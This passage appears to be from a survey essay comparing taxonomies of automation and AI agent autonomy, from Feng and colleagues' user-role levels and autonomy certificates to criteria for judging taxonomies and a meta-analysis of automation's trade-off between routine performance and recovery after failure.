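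An agent's capability also affects whether the user has the role the developer intended. A level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. If it doesn't recognise that deleting a folder is one of them, it will delete the folder without asking the approver. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Users can reduce it by specifying in advance which actions need approval, but this only covers the actions they think of.

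Feng and colleagues propose using the levels in *autonomy certificates*. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would have to show that the agent works at that level and no higher, and reapply after any change to its tools or environment.

Such a certificate would not be a safety rating. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent earning money by itself, which some AI companies treat as a warning sign. A level 5 agent might succeed where a level 4 agent fails. But if the level 4 agent fails only because it needs a single approval, the two pose similar risks.

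### Levels adapted from driving

In 2025, the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel adapted the SAE driving levels to AI agents. Lassiter and Bent summarise this scale, in which *principal* means the person or organisation the agent works for.

| Level | What the agent does | What is left to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restricted | One task | Direct oversight of all the others |
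| 2. Partial | A range of tasks | Staying engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| 3. Intermediate | Most tasks | Input on critical decisions |
| 4. High | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversight outside those circumstances |
| 5. Full | All tasks | Nothing |

Level 4 has an equivalent of driving automation's operational design domain, and level 2 has an equivalent of the attentive driver. Unlike driving, however, the work of a general-purpose agent has no fixed list of parts, so an analyst has to decide what counts as a task.

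The level assigned to an agent can depend on how the analyst counts tasks. Suppose an agent in a customer service office handles six of ten kinds of request without help, but the other four take up 80% of the staff's time. The agent does most of the tasks if the analyst counts kinds of request, but only a small part of them if the analyst counts hours.

The scale also combines what an agent can do with what it is allowed to do unsupervised. Lassiter and Bent include it among the many assessments of autonomy that rely on capability. Feng and colleagues don't model their scheme on the driving levels, but it is closer to J3016 in this respect, because both assign a level by the role designers give the person.

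### Where the schemes disagree

Some disagreements are only about names. Lassiter and Bent also describe a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose levels describe the AI's role. "Consultant" is the AI's role at level 2 of that scale, but the user's role at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale. Level 5 of the Morris scale, full autonomy, is called "AI as an agent", a standard that most products sold as agents do not meet.

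Scales also differ in how they order the levels. In the four-step scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, the system only makes recommendations at the first step. The second step is management by consent, the third is management by exception, and the fourth has no human involvement.

Consider two hypothetical versions of an agent that pays a company's suppliers. Both read the invoices, match them to orders and prepare the payments. One waits for a clerk to approve each payment, and the other pays after an hour unless the clerk objects. The scales' short definitions suggest roughly these positions:

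| Scale | Pays only after approval | Pays unless the clerk objects |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4 of 5 | Between 4 and 5 |
| OECD | 2 of 4 ("low-action autonomy") | 3 of 4 ("medium-action autonomy") |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3 of 5 | 3 or 4 of 5 |

The version that waits for approval is in the lower half of the OECD scale, which is based on who authorises a single action, because the clerk authorises every payment. It is near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, which covers the whole job, because the agent does most of the work before the clerk is involved. Someone who hears only that the agent has "low autonomy" might wrongly assume that the clerk reads the invoices.

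### What the agent can reach, and what people can undo

None of these scales records how much damage a wrong action could do. An agent that sorts a photo collection and one that files tax returns could both have the user as approver. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a second scale to address this. They keep the five user roles for autonomy and define five levels of agency:

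1. The agent only reasons and writes, using material that someone gives it.
2. It can also use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to reverse, such as creating a draft record.
5. It can make changes that are costly to reverse, such as submitting a filing or making a payment.

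On this scale, an action's reversibility does not depend on who authorises it. A clerk's approval, for example, does not make a payment easier to recover. Developers can, however, change the action itself. If the agent writes to a draft that someone later commits to the official record, its own action drops from level 5 to level 4.

Feng and colleagues say that autonomy and agency can vary independently, while Safin and Balta say that designers in regulated settings must choose them together. These positions are compatible. An agent can have any combination of the two, but as its autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes, so it is safer to limit what it can change. For example, Safin and Balta consider high autonomy viable for an agent that monitors new legislation and posts summaries, because it cannot alter any official record. Their curves illustrating the trade-off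 are sketches and are not based on measurements.

One worked example is a public organisation that receives a stream of documents. An agent assigns each document to a department, summarises it and emails it there. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but left this step out of the working system once the classifier was accurate enough. The agent now refers a document to an expert only when the classifier's confidence is low. It therefore operates at autonomy level 5 for most documents and at level 4 for those it refers to an expert.

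Safin and Balta classify the emails as reversible actions, at agency level 4, because the recipients can notice a mistake. This is debatable, because forwarding a misdirected document to the right department does not undo the recipient having read someone's confidential data.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) assesses such harms separately. An assessor selects one of the five user roles and also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the systems it can reach, how many people an error could affect, whether its actions are reversible and how data could leave the system. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so an agent that scores 3 on reversibility and 1 on the other eleven dimensions is high-risk even though its average is about 1.2.

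The ARC rule also automatically places any agent at autonomy level 5 in the high-risk tier. This would include the legislation monitor, which Safin and Balta regard as acceptable because it can only read. The ARC rule is more cautious, but it gives developers less reason to restrict a fully autonomous agent's tools, because the agent stays in the top tier anyway.

### Operators, supervisors and owners

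All these scales describe a single user or principal, but several people may oversee the same agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) distinguishes three human roles in software security, where AI models now write code, defend systems and search for flaws.

| Role | Authority | When the person is involved | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Performs or approves individual actions | Before each action | Skill at the task, relevant information and enough time |
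| Supervisor | Adjusts the limits within which the machine acts alone, and can veto or halt it | During operation, and in later audits | An overview of the whole system |
| Accountable owner | Decides what the system should do, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results | When setting or changing policy, and after an incident | Independence from the team that builds or runs the models |

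Someone Ghanem calls an operator might only approve actions, and Feng and colleagues would call that person an approver. Their scheme has no counterpart to the accountable owner. This is a serious omission for a level 5 agent, because the observer, who can only watch the agent and switch it off, may not be the person who chose to let it run unsupervised.

Ghanem assigns levels to actions and not to whole agents. The five levels run from L0, where a person does the work, through advice (L1), approval of each action (L2) and action within limits that people set in advance (L3), to full autonomy (L4). Five criteria determine the highest acceptable level:

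- how serious an error would be
- whether someone could reverse it
- how much time there is to decide, compared with the time a competent person needs
- whether an independent check exists
- whether an attacker could influence the agent's inputs

Suppose an agent detects an attempt to break into a company's accounts. It has ten seconds to block the source, but a person would need two minutes to review the evidence. Approval would come too late, so the company must either let the agent act within limits or not automate the response. Ghanem allows this kind of action at L3 if the block expires automatically, and allows testing for flaws in an isolated copy of the software at L4. Writing code that controls who can log in stays at L2, and only people may change the system's specification.

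OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, already varied the user's role in a similar way. It asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Feng and colleagues rated the whole product at level 2, based on its public release as of June 2025. Their rating describes how the user and agent usually worked together, while rating each action would show where the user had to step in.

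Ghanem's procedure leaves the accountable owner to define what counts as a "high" or "low" score on each criterion, so two companies could follow it correctly and still assign different levels to the same action.

### Rating an agent from its code

An analyst can assign some levels without running the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried this on ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. Three researchers read the code and rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes.

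They looked for particular settings, such as the one in AutoGen that controls whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Another AutoGen setting determines whether the agent runs its code inside a container, a closed-off environment that keeps the code from altering the host computer.

The table shows how many applications received each rating after the researchers reached a consensus. It also shows their initial agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance.

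| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only: 0 | Preset tools: 2 | Can run any code: 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Restricted access: 1 | Container: 2 | Internet and host computer: 7 | 0.60 |
| Coordination of agents | Fixed sequence: 2 | Flexible, with a limit: 5 | No limit: 3 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consulted: 2 | Consulted about stopping: 1 | Never consulted: 7 | 0.65 |
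| Visibility to the user | Dashboard or explanations: 5 | Logs: 5 | No logs: 0 | 0.47 |

The overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. The low figure for actions is partly a statistical effect. When eight out of ten applications belong in the same category, raters will often agree by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement. If the individual ratings had the same 8-to-2 split as the consensus, a kappa of 0.30 would mean pairs of raters agreed about 78% of the time. Actions were also hard to rate because developers can add their own tools, which the standard AutoGen settings do not show.

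The rating for human involvement had better agreement but is harder to interpret. Cihon and colleagues report that two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one component that requires a person and others that work without one. Yet the consensus rating was "never" for Dream Team and "always" for GraphRAG. The person may be a fallback in one and the main source of input in the other, but a single rating cannot show that difference. It also does not show what the person is approving. Cihon and colleagues ask, without answering, whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click.

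Code inspection can establish what an application's settings permit. It is inexpensive and doesn't require running a potentially harmful agent. It can also reveal habits among developers. Most kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, but the developers of one application, Composio, consistently turned off the protective container. Code inspection can't establish whether users read what they approve or how often an agent asks for help in practice. Ten applications from one framework are also too few to show how autonomous agents are in general.

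### Rating an agent by the help it needs

Feng and colleagues object that code inspection misses the interaction between user and agent. They propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which someone stands by to help the agent with a set of test tasks:

1. The agent first works alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the helper approves or rejects its actions, as a level 4 user would. If that is not enough, the helper gives feedback as a consultant, and so on down the scale.
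3. The evaluator assigns the level at which the agent first reaches the required success rate.

The helper may be a person or another AI agent. Feng and colleagues describe this as a sketch and report no trial of it.

An agent's level would depend heavily on the required success rate. For example, an agent might complete 70% of the tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with a consultant's feedback. With a required success rate of 65%, it would be at level 5; with 80%, at level 4; and with 90%, at level 3. Harder tasks would also lower its level.

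The procedure therefore measures how much help an agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. A developer could raise the agent's level by installing a better model without changing the interface. This fits poorly with the claim that autonomy is a design choice. It also matters for certificates, which are supposed to state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The supplier-payment agent might complete every test task alone and so reach level 5, even though its working version cannot pay anyone until the clerk approves. Code inspection could confirm that the approval step exists, while the assisted evaluation would show how well the agent performs without it.

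## If no taxonomy is simply correct, what makes one better than another?

One taxonomy is better than another for a particular purpose if it better marks the differences that matter for that purpose. For example, the two versions of the supplier-payment agent and a Patriot battery in automatic mode can be accurately grouped in two ways. If the categories depend on what happens when the person stays silent, the agent that pays after an hour belongs with the Patriot battery, because both go ahead. If they depend on how much harm a mistake could do, the two payment agents belong together, apart from the battery. An auditor checking whether a clerk authorised every payment needs the first grouping, and an official deciding which systems require a safety review may need the second.

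The argument has three steps:

1. People can group the same systems in many accurate ways. By 2016, there were enough schemes for automation alone that Vagia, Transeth and Fjerdingen (2016), in *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years*, devoted a whole review to them.
2. People group things for a purpose, such as auditing payments or choosing a design.
3. Since accuracy cannot settle which grouping to use, the test should be whether a grouping marks the differences that matter for its purpose.

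### Who has made this argument?

The fullest version of this view comes from outside automation research. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) wanted a method that would produce useful taxonomies, not necessarily "best" or "correct" ones. They thought nobody could define the best taxonomy, and that it might change over time. They also cite the view that a taxonomy has no truth value, although it can contribute to theories that do. For example, the definition of level 3 as "the computer narrows the options to a few" is neither true nor false, but the claim that a particular sonar system is at level 3 is either true or false.

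Their example is a taxonomy of computers for buyers. The categories should reflect memory and processor speed if the buyers care about processing power, or the user interface and how many programs can run at once if they care about how they will use the computer. Nickerson and colleagues call this guiding property the *meta-characteristic*, and suggest asking the taxonomy's future users what they need before choosing it.

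In automation research, several of Sheridan's remarks fit this argument, although he did not set it out in steps. He had earlier written that he and Verplank never meant the ten levels as guidance for designers. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, quote a 2018 comment in which he again denied that the levels were "a prescription for designing automation". In the same comment, he cited the driving levels adopted by the US road safety regulator as an example of levels that do not suit their context. This criticism applies the test in step 3, because it judges a set of levels by how well they suit a particular use.

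Sheridan also doubted that one scheme could serve every use. Writing for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, he compared modelling people's relation to automation with modelling "management", and thought it unreasonable to expect a single model of something so general.

### Does the world supply the right categories?

Philosophers call a grouping a *natural kind* if it reflects how the world is, regardless of anyone's purposes. Gold is a standard example because every gold atom has 79 protons, which helps explain many of gold's other properties. If supervision came in natural kinds, a taxonomy that matched them would be correct in a way that its rivals were not.

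According to an article in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey emphasised that people classify things for a purpose, while John Stuart Mill distinguished natural classifications from artificial ones. In Mill's account, the members of a natural class share a great many properties besides the one used to sort them. Pieces of sulphur are alike in countless ways, while white things have little in common except being white.

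Levels of automation don't seem to be natural categories like sulphur, because engineers can build almost anything in between. For example, nothing in the machine itself marks a boundary between levels 5, 6 and 7 of the ten-level scale. At level 6, the machine announces an action and then waits *t* seconds for a veto. As *t* shrinks towards zero, this becomes level 7, where the machine acts and then reports. As *t* grows without limit, it becomes level 5, where the machine never acts without approval.

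Whether a veto is long enough to use depends on the people who operate the machine. If an operator needs at least 12 seconds to notice the message, judge the plan and press the key, a ten-second veto gives no more control than level 7, but a thirty-second veto gives more. A taxonomy that separated usable vetoes from unusable ones would come closer to Mill's idea of a natural class, because whether a veto is usable probably affects many other things, such as how many errors operators catch.

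Dewey and Mill can therefore both be partly right about supervision. People use a taxonomy to learn what matters for their purpose, but which categories can show them that depends on facts about people and machines.

### Can a useful taxonomy still be wrong?

The definitions in a taxonomy may be neither true nor false, but people who use them often make further claims that can be wrong. The most common is that the categories have an order.

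Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy, according to a 2013 report quoted in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. After training pilots and flying with these policies, the airlines concluded that this approach "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in different combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

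If pilots could switch four cockpit features on and off independently, there would be 16 combinations. A ladder of levels that started with everything off and added one feature at a time would include only five of them. It would also have to rank the autopilot above or below the automatic throttle, although one steers and the other controls thrust.

The airlines gave up the hierarchy because it didn't work, so it also failed the test of usefulness. But they needed operational experience to find this out, when anyone who had listed the 16 combinations could have found the mistake on paper. Checking a taxonomy's factual assumptions is an easy way to predict whether it will be useful.

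The airlines could also have kept the categories and dropped the order, for example by naming the most common combinations. J3016 does this by calling its levels nominal, though people still treat them as a scale.

More seriously, Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the whole idea of levels is faulty. They borrow an argument from Nehemiah Jordan, the critic of the Fitts list, who wrote that when a science reaches a dead end despite hard work, the cause is probably its concepts and not a shortage of facts. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, refining the levels will not make them more useful, because the levels leave out whatever determines how people and machines perform together. Only evidence about how well the levels predict that performance can settle this.

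### Useful to whom, and for what?

Calling a taxonomy "useful" means little unless we say who would use it and for what decision. Kaber defended levels of automation partly by calling them "handy". Jamieson and Skraaning replied by asking how handy a model could be if it predicted poorly. Both sides could be right, because levels might help start a discussion about design options but be useless for forecasting an operator's workload.

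In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) recommends different methods for different phases of a system's life. For the concept phase, when designers are listing possible ways to divide the work, he recommends the levels from his 1999 paper with Endsley. For detailed design, he suggests a version that also describes the likely effects on the operator. He doesn't recommend either for the development and testing phase, when designers can study a prototype instead.

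He also summarises other researchers' views. Missy Cummings saw no use for the levels in design beyond classifying systems. Neelam Naikar objected that the levels record who does what, while a designer may need to know who *can* do what. For example, a nurse and a computer might both be able to adjust a drip, even though the computer normally does it. A level that records only the usual arrangement would not show this overlap, which is valuable if one of them is unavailable.

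A taxonomy can also be useful to one party while harming another. Canellas and Haga criticise level 2 of J3016, at which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver does whatever remains. They call this *leftover allocation*, a habit Kaber and Endsley had also described among designers. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to someone in a two-person team who lacks the instructions their partner has, must be ready to finish the job without warning, and will take all the blame if it fails.

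Level 2 is a useful category for a carmaker's lawyer because it makes clear that the driver is responsible, but it is much less useful for a driver because it does not show whether anyone could do the job well. Judging taxonomies by usefulness does not settle whose purpose should come first. That is a political and ethical question, and anyone choosing a taxonomy for a law or a standard has to answer it openly.

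Canellas and Haga go further and treat the levels themselves as a cause of unsafe designs and fatal crashes. They give good reasons to think people are bad at the tasks level 2 leaves to them. But carmakers might have built the same systems without the label, so the article doesn't show that a different taxonomy would have prevented the crashes. SAE also states that J3016 is not a specification and imposes no requirements.

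This disclaimer does not settle the matter, because people use taxonomies for unintended purposes. An article in the magazine Technology and Society objects that the driving levels are a poor roadmap for innovation because they progress toward full automation without indicating whether it is desirable. SAE did not publish them as a roadmap, but a scale that runs from "no automation" to "full automation" is easy to read as one. It is fair to judge a taxonomy by its foreseeable uses as well as its intended ones.

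### Eight criteria and how to test them

Usefulness is easier to assess against separate criteria. Each of the eight below includes a test that a taxonomy could fail.

| Criterion | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant distinctions | Look for two systems with the same label that the user ought to treat differently | Two driverless taxi fleets at level 4, for a company deciding how many remote supervisors to hire |
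| Ease of application | Ask the intended users to classify real systems without the author's help | Levels that require an analyst to separate sensation from perception |
| Shared understanding | Ask people from different professions what a label means for the supervisor | "Supervisory control", which is much broader for Sheridan than for Endsley and Kaber |
| Coverage without overlap | Classify a random sample of systems, and count those that fit no category or more than one | An agent that acts unless the user objects, which falls between two of Feng and colleagues' levels |
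| Economy | Merge two categories and see whether any decision changes | Levels 7, 8 and 9 of the ten-level scale, for someone interested only in authority |
| Prediction | Use the label to predict something that played no part in assigning it, then check | A J3016 level, as a guide to whether the driver is awake |
| Help with design | Give the taxonomy to one of two similar design teams, and compare the problems they find | The ten-level scale, which has no procedure for choosing a level |
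| Room for new systems | Classify a system that appeared after the taxonomy did | The car that asks its driver to take over but can also stop by itself, which fitted neither level 3 nor level 4 in 2016 |

Most of these count as failures only for some users of a taxonomy. Someone interested in authority doesn't need to distinguish between levels 7, 8 and 9, but an investigator trying to find out why an operator didn't know what a machine had done needs that distinction.

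The prediction test is easy to misapply because some apparent predictions only repeat a level's definition. For example, level 6 is defined by the machine acting if the operator stays silent, so saying that it will do so isn't a prediction. The claim that operators will miss more mistakes at level 6 than at level 5 is a real prediction, because an analyst can assign the levels without knowing how many mistakes anyone missed.

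People may misunderstand each other even when they use the same words. *A Taxonomy for Improving Dialog* (Hooper, Duffy and colleagues, 2015) describes a US Air Force project that brought together people who build software agents and people who design the screens for operating them. The two groups seldom used the same terms, and when they did, they meant different things by them. The paper proposes four terms with fixed definitions. Two of these are *observability*, which concerns what an agent is doing, and *transparency*, which concerns how or why it is doing it. Each has five levels, from "none" to "complete".

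Fixed definitions did not entirely remove the problem. Hooper and colleagues acknowledge that one person may consider an agent completely transparent because everyone knows it steers around obstacles, while another wants to know how its algorithm does so. They still expected the taxonomy to improve communication, which is plausible because the two people would at least know they were disagreeing about transparency. But the paper offers the levels as initial thoughts and does not measure whether the groups understood each other better.

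### Two earlier lists of criteria

Nickerson and colleagues proposed five necessary conditions for a useful taxonomy, and gave questions for checking each one:

- **Concise:** is the number of dimensions manageable?
- **Robust:** do the categories separate the objects well enough to be of interest?
- **Comprehensive:** can it classify every object, or every object in a random sample?
- **Extendible:** is it easy to add a dimension or a category?
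- **Explanatory:** what do the categories explain about an object?

They also define a taxonomy as one or more dimensions, each with at least two categories, where every object belongs to exactly one category in each dimension. The ten-level scale does not meet this definition because its levels overlap. The hybrid arrangement that Johnson and colleagues described, in which the computer allows time for a veto and afterwards reports only on request, fits both level 6 and level 8.

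Nickerson and colleagues needed such conditions because researchers often built taxonomies without a stated method. They surveyed 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies and classified 24 as intuitive, meaning that the categories came from the researchers' sense of what was reasonable. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues were still trying to address this problem eight years later in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (2021).

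Their conditions are less demanding than they appear. No answer to the question for "explanatory" clearly counts as a failure. For "concise", they suggest a possible range of five to nine dimensions, based on a well-known estimate of how many items people can keep in mind. They also say that a taxonomy with one dimension and two categories would not usually be useful. But the distinction between management by consent and management by exception has just one dimension and two categories, and it may be all an air defence commander needs to know what happens if the operator doesn't respond.

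Nickerson and colleagues accept that their conditions do not guarantee usefulness. The only sufficient condition they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, and they admit that this is circular. Use is also an unreliable test, because people may use a taxonomy for reasons that don't show its categories are good. A carmaker in China may use the driving levels because the law requires it, and a researcher may use the ten-level scale because reviewers expect it.

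The psychologists Edwin Fleishman and Marilyn Quaintance put more weight on measurement in their 1984 book *Taxonomies of Human Performance*. They classified human tasks, such as tracking a target or detecting a signal. They cared about reliability (whether different raters describe a task the same way), validity (whether the categories correspond to real differences in performance) and utility (whether the results help anyone).

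Fleishman had earlier led a research programme on this subject at the American Institutes for Research. It aimed to give researchers and decision makers a common language, and to better predict human performance by combining taxonomies with data and decision rules. The intended uses were training, equipment design and staff selection. Another report from the institutes argued that some taxonomies built in laboratories were too far removed from the real world to produce useful tools.

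| Criterion | Nickerson and colleagues | Fleishman and Quaintance |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant distinctions | Robust | Part of validity |
| Ease of application | Only as a reason to be concise | Part of utility |
| Shared understanding | Not listed | Reliability |
| Coverage without overlap | Comprehensive, and part of the definition | Needed for reliable classification |
| Economy | Concise | Part of utility |
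| Prediction | Not required | Validity |
| Help with design | Depends on the intended use | Utility |
| Room for new systems | Extendible | Less prominent |

The match is approximate, but the lists clearly differ on prediction. Nickerson and colleagues rejected, as a general condition, other researchers' requirement that knowing an object's class should allow people to infer properties they have not observed. They contended that even the Linnaean taxonomy of living things does not meet it. This is surprising, since anyone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can infer that the females produce milk. But they had a reason to leave prediction out, because their taxonomy of mobile applications was meant to help developers see whether a new application was really new and where there were gaps, and neither task requires predicting anyone's performance.

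A design team could check the 2013 conditions in an afternoon by examining the taxonomy and some examples. Checking reliability and validity would take several raters and measurements of people at work. The extra work is usually justified in supervisory control, where a label may influence how much a tired operator has to notice.

### When the criteria conflict

No taxonomy can be best on every criterion. The clearest conflict is between economy and detail, which Nickerson and colleagues describe as a conflict between conciseness and robustness. A taxonomy with fewer categories is easier to learn, but each category includes a wider variety of systems.

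At Airbus, Ruscio and colleagues chose six levels for each stage of a task because they judged that analysts could manage that many and that fewer might hide relevant differences. They based this judgement on experience and planned to validate the scheme later.

Using several dimensions can reduce the conflict between keeping definitions few and describing many arrangements. Suppose one dimension records authority (the person must approve, the person can veto, or the computer has the final say) and another records reporting (always, on request, or when the computer chooses). An analyst has to learn only six definitions but can describe 3 × 3 = 9 arrangements, including the hybrid that fits two of the ten levels. A single list would need nine entries to cover them.

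The advantage grows quickly, because the number of definitions is found by adding the levels in each column, while the number of possible profiles is found by multiplying them. Save's matrix for air traffic tools has columns with 6, 6, 7 and 9 levels, including the manual ones, so analysts learn 28 definitions and can record 2,268 different profiles.

The matrix requires four ratings for each system, and many pairs of profiles can't be ranked against each other. Few people outside the field will remember what C4 means, whereas a car buyer can learn six driving levels. A matrix is therefore better for engineers comparing tools than for a showroom notice, where a short list works better.

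Changing a taxonomy to make room for new systems can conflict with shared understanding of its levels. Since Sheridan's 2014 revision of the ten levels, readers have had to know which list a writer is using. If SAE had inserted a level between 3 and 4 and renumbered the rest, anyone reading "level 4" in a law or contract would have had to check the document's date to know which level it meant.

Covering more kinds of systems can also make a taxonomy less useful for prediction. A taxonomy only for tools that detect conflicts between aircraft can distinguish automatic alerts from alerts on request, a difference that affected how well those tools worked in complex airspace. A taxonomy for every kind of machine has to use vaguer categories, and the systems in each category have so little in common that it is hard to predict anything about all of them.

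### What a single level conceals

Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, used an email filter to show how much a single level can leave out. In a 2018 commentary, another reply to Kaber, Miller argues that the relationship between people and automation is continuous and has many dimensions. Any set of levels divides it into blocks and treats everything within a block as the same.

Consider a filter that receives 1,000 messages in a month. This illustration assumes that it treats them in four ways.

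| What the filter does | Messages | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the message without telling the user | 50 | 9 or 10 |
| Moves it to a junk folder, which the user can open | 150 | 8 |
| Delivers it with a warning and a suggestion to delete it | 20 | 4 |
| Delivers it normally | 780 | Unclear |

An analyst who gives the whole filter one label might choose level 8, because the junk folder is its most familiar feature. But that label hides the difference between junking a message and deleting it, which matters most to someone waiting for a job offer. The user can recover an offer from the junk folder but may never know that a deleted one arrived. An average level would be no better, because the filter doesn't handle any message at that level.

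Giving each stage of the task its own level would still hide the four treatments, because they are all outcomes of the same decision stage and would share one level. Miller also says that a label for one stage can misrepresent what the filter does and how it interacts with its users. An analyst could label each kind of message separately, as Ghanem does for the actions of a security agent, but the number of labels then grows with the number of cases.

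Miller still thinks discrete levels can be highly productive when they strip away confusing detail and leave the relationships that explain what happens. If the number of important messages people lost depended almost entirely on whether they could recover what the filter removed, two categories would be enough. An analyst could ignore the wording of the warnings and the position of the junk folder.

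But to define those two categories with confidence, someone must already know that recovery is what matters. Miller argues that researchers don't yet know enough about people and automation to decide which details they can safely ignore. He therefore wants them to develop better models before they define levels.

This order may be too strict for research, because researchers can use a provisional taxonomy to find out what matters. *Towards the Development of a Taxonomic Theory* argues that some taxonomies, under certain conditions, can become the basis for theories that explain or predict. In the SESAR project, researchers sorted 26 examples of automation before observing that higher levels were not always better. Researchers can redraw their categories after such a result more easily than a regulator who has written a level into law, so the regulator has more reason to follow Miller's advice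 and wait for a better model.

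## Do levels predict how people perform, and do they help designers?

In laboratory experiments, the more automation people have, the better they usually perform while it works and the worse they usually perform when it fails. Researchers disagree about whether professionals show the same pattern, because few studies have tested them in realistic conditions. The answer matters to designers, who want to know how a system will affect its operators before they build it.

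### Two early experiments

Endsley and Kaber tested their ten-level scheme on 30 people doing a simulated control task that kept changing and required a lot of thought. The automation failed several times, and the participants had to carry on without it.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that the effects of automation differ by function. When everything worked, people gained most from having the computer implement the actions, but after a failure, people who had not been implementing the actions themselves recovered less well. Having the computer select the options lowered workload and improved situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly.

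In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley studied students controlling a simulated remote robot at five levels of automation. With more automation, the students performed somewhat better in routine operation and reported a lower workload. But they were less aware of the situation and did worse when they had to take over after a failure.

Both experiments showed that automation can help during normal operation and cause problems afterwards. Awareness improved in the first experiment when the computer made the selection, but declined in the second as automation increased. Neither experiment was large enough to be conclusive.

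### Combining 18 studies

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis that statistically combined 18 earlier studies, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each study from least to most automated, using the three rules for degree of automation. None of the studies compared a high level at an early stage with a low level at a later one, so they never had to rank a pair like System A and System B.

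They then ranked the results and calculated how closely the two rankings matched, using a correlation called Kendall's tau. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if they are reversed and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, a study might compare low, medium and high automation, which makes three pairs of conditions:

- If performance improves significantly at each step, all three pairs are in the expected order and tau is 1.
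- If only the high condition differs from the others, two pairs are in the expected order and one is tied. Tau is then 0.82.
- If none of the differences is statistically significant, Onnasch and colleagues entered 0.

The size of an improvement does not affect the score. A study with two conditions scores 1 for any significant improvement, whether 2% or 50%. Onnasch and colleagues chose this method because few of the original studies reported effect sizes.

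| Measure | Number of studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | 0.29 |
| Performance on a second task after the breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as rated by the participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

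Wickens and his colleagues call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The benefit in routine work is the best-supported part of the trade-off. Twelve of the 16 studies found this benefit, three found no effect and one found the opposite.

The workload result is much weaker. Six studies found that workload fell as automation increased, two found that it rose and four found no effect. The meta-analysis gives a p-value of 0.056, but its test statistic (*t* = −1.28 for 12 studies) corresponds to about 0.11.

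The figure for situation awareness also needs care, because the measure includes some performance errors. Onnasch and colleagues counted it as a loss of awareness when a participant followed bad advice from the automation without noticing it was bad. This inference is reasonable, but a person can know what is happening and still trust the computer too much.

Endsley and Kaber's experiment shows that a level number may not predict performance well. They found that recovery suffered when people stopped implementing actions, yet in the meta-analysis, the correlation between degree of automation and recovery in their experiment is only 0.03. The number is a poor guide to this effect because the person implements nothing at level 3 of their scale but shares that work again at level 4.

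The meta-analysis also gives a correlation of 0.80 between automation and workload for the same experiment. This is hard to reconcile with the lower workload that Endsley and Kaber reported when the computer selected the options, as it does at the top three levels.

### A boundary between analysis and action

Onnasch and colleagues found that the type of training, the number of tasks and the design of the display made no clear difference to the strength of the trade-off, although there were too few studies to rule out an effect.

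The stage of automation seemed to matter more. In six studies, one condition only helped people gather or analyse information, while another also helped them choose an action. In air traffic control, for example, one tool might predict a conflict between two aircraft, while another also shows the controller which aircraft should climb. In these six studies, the average correlation with routine performance rose from 0.51 to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown went from −0.34 to −0.90.

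Their explanation is that choosing an action helps people stay aware of the situation. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they produce it themselves. A controller who works out that one aircraft should climb has to consider the traffic above it, and so knows more about that traffic if the tool stops working.

But the figure of −0.90 rests on very little evidence, because only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both studies, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Endsley and Kaber's results point to a different boundary. In their experiment, recovery was worse when people no longer implemented actions themselves, but automated selection was associated with better awareness.

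Onnasch and colleagues doubted the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because they found no degree below which the benefits came without risk. They also advised designers to give people some part in choosing and implementing actions if manual takeover is a serious concern. Parasuraman and colleagues had given similar advice for risky decisions in air traffic control.

### Do professionals show the same pattern?

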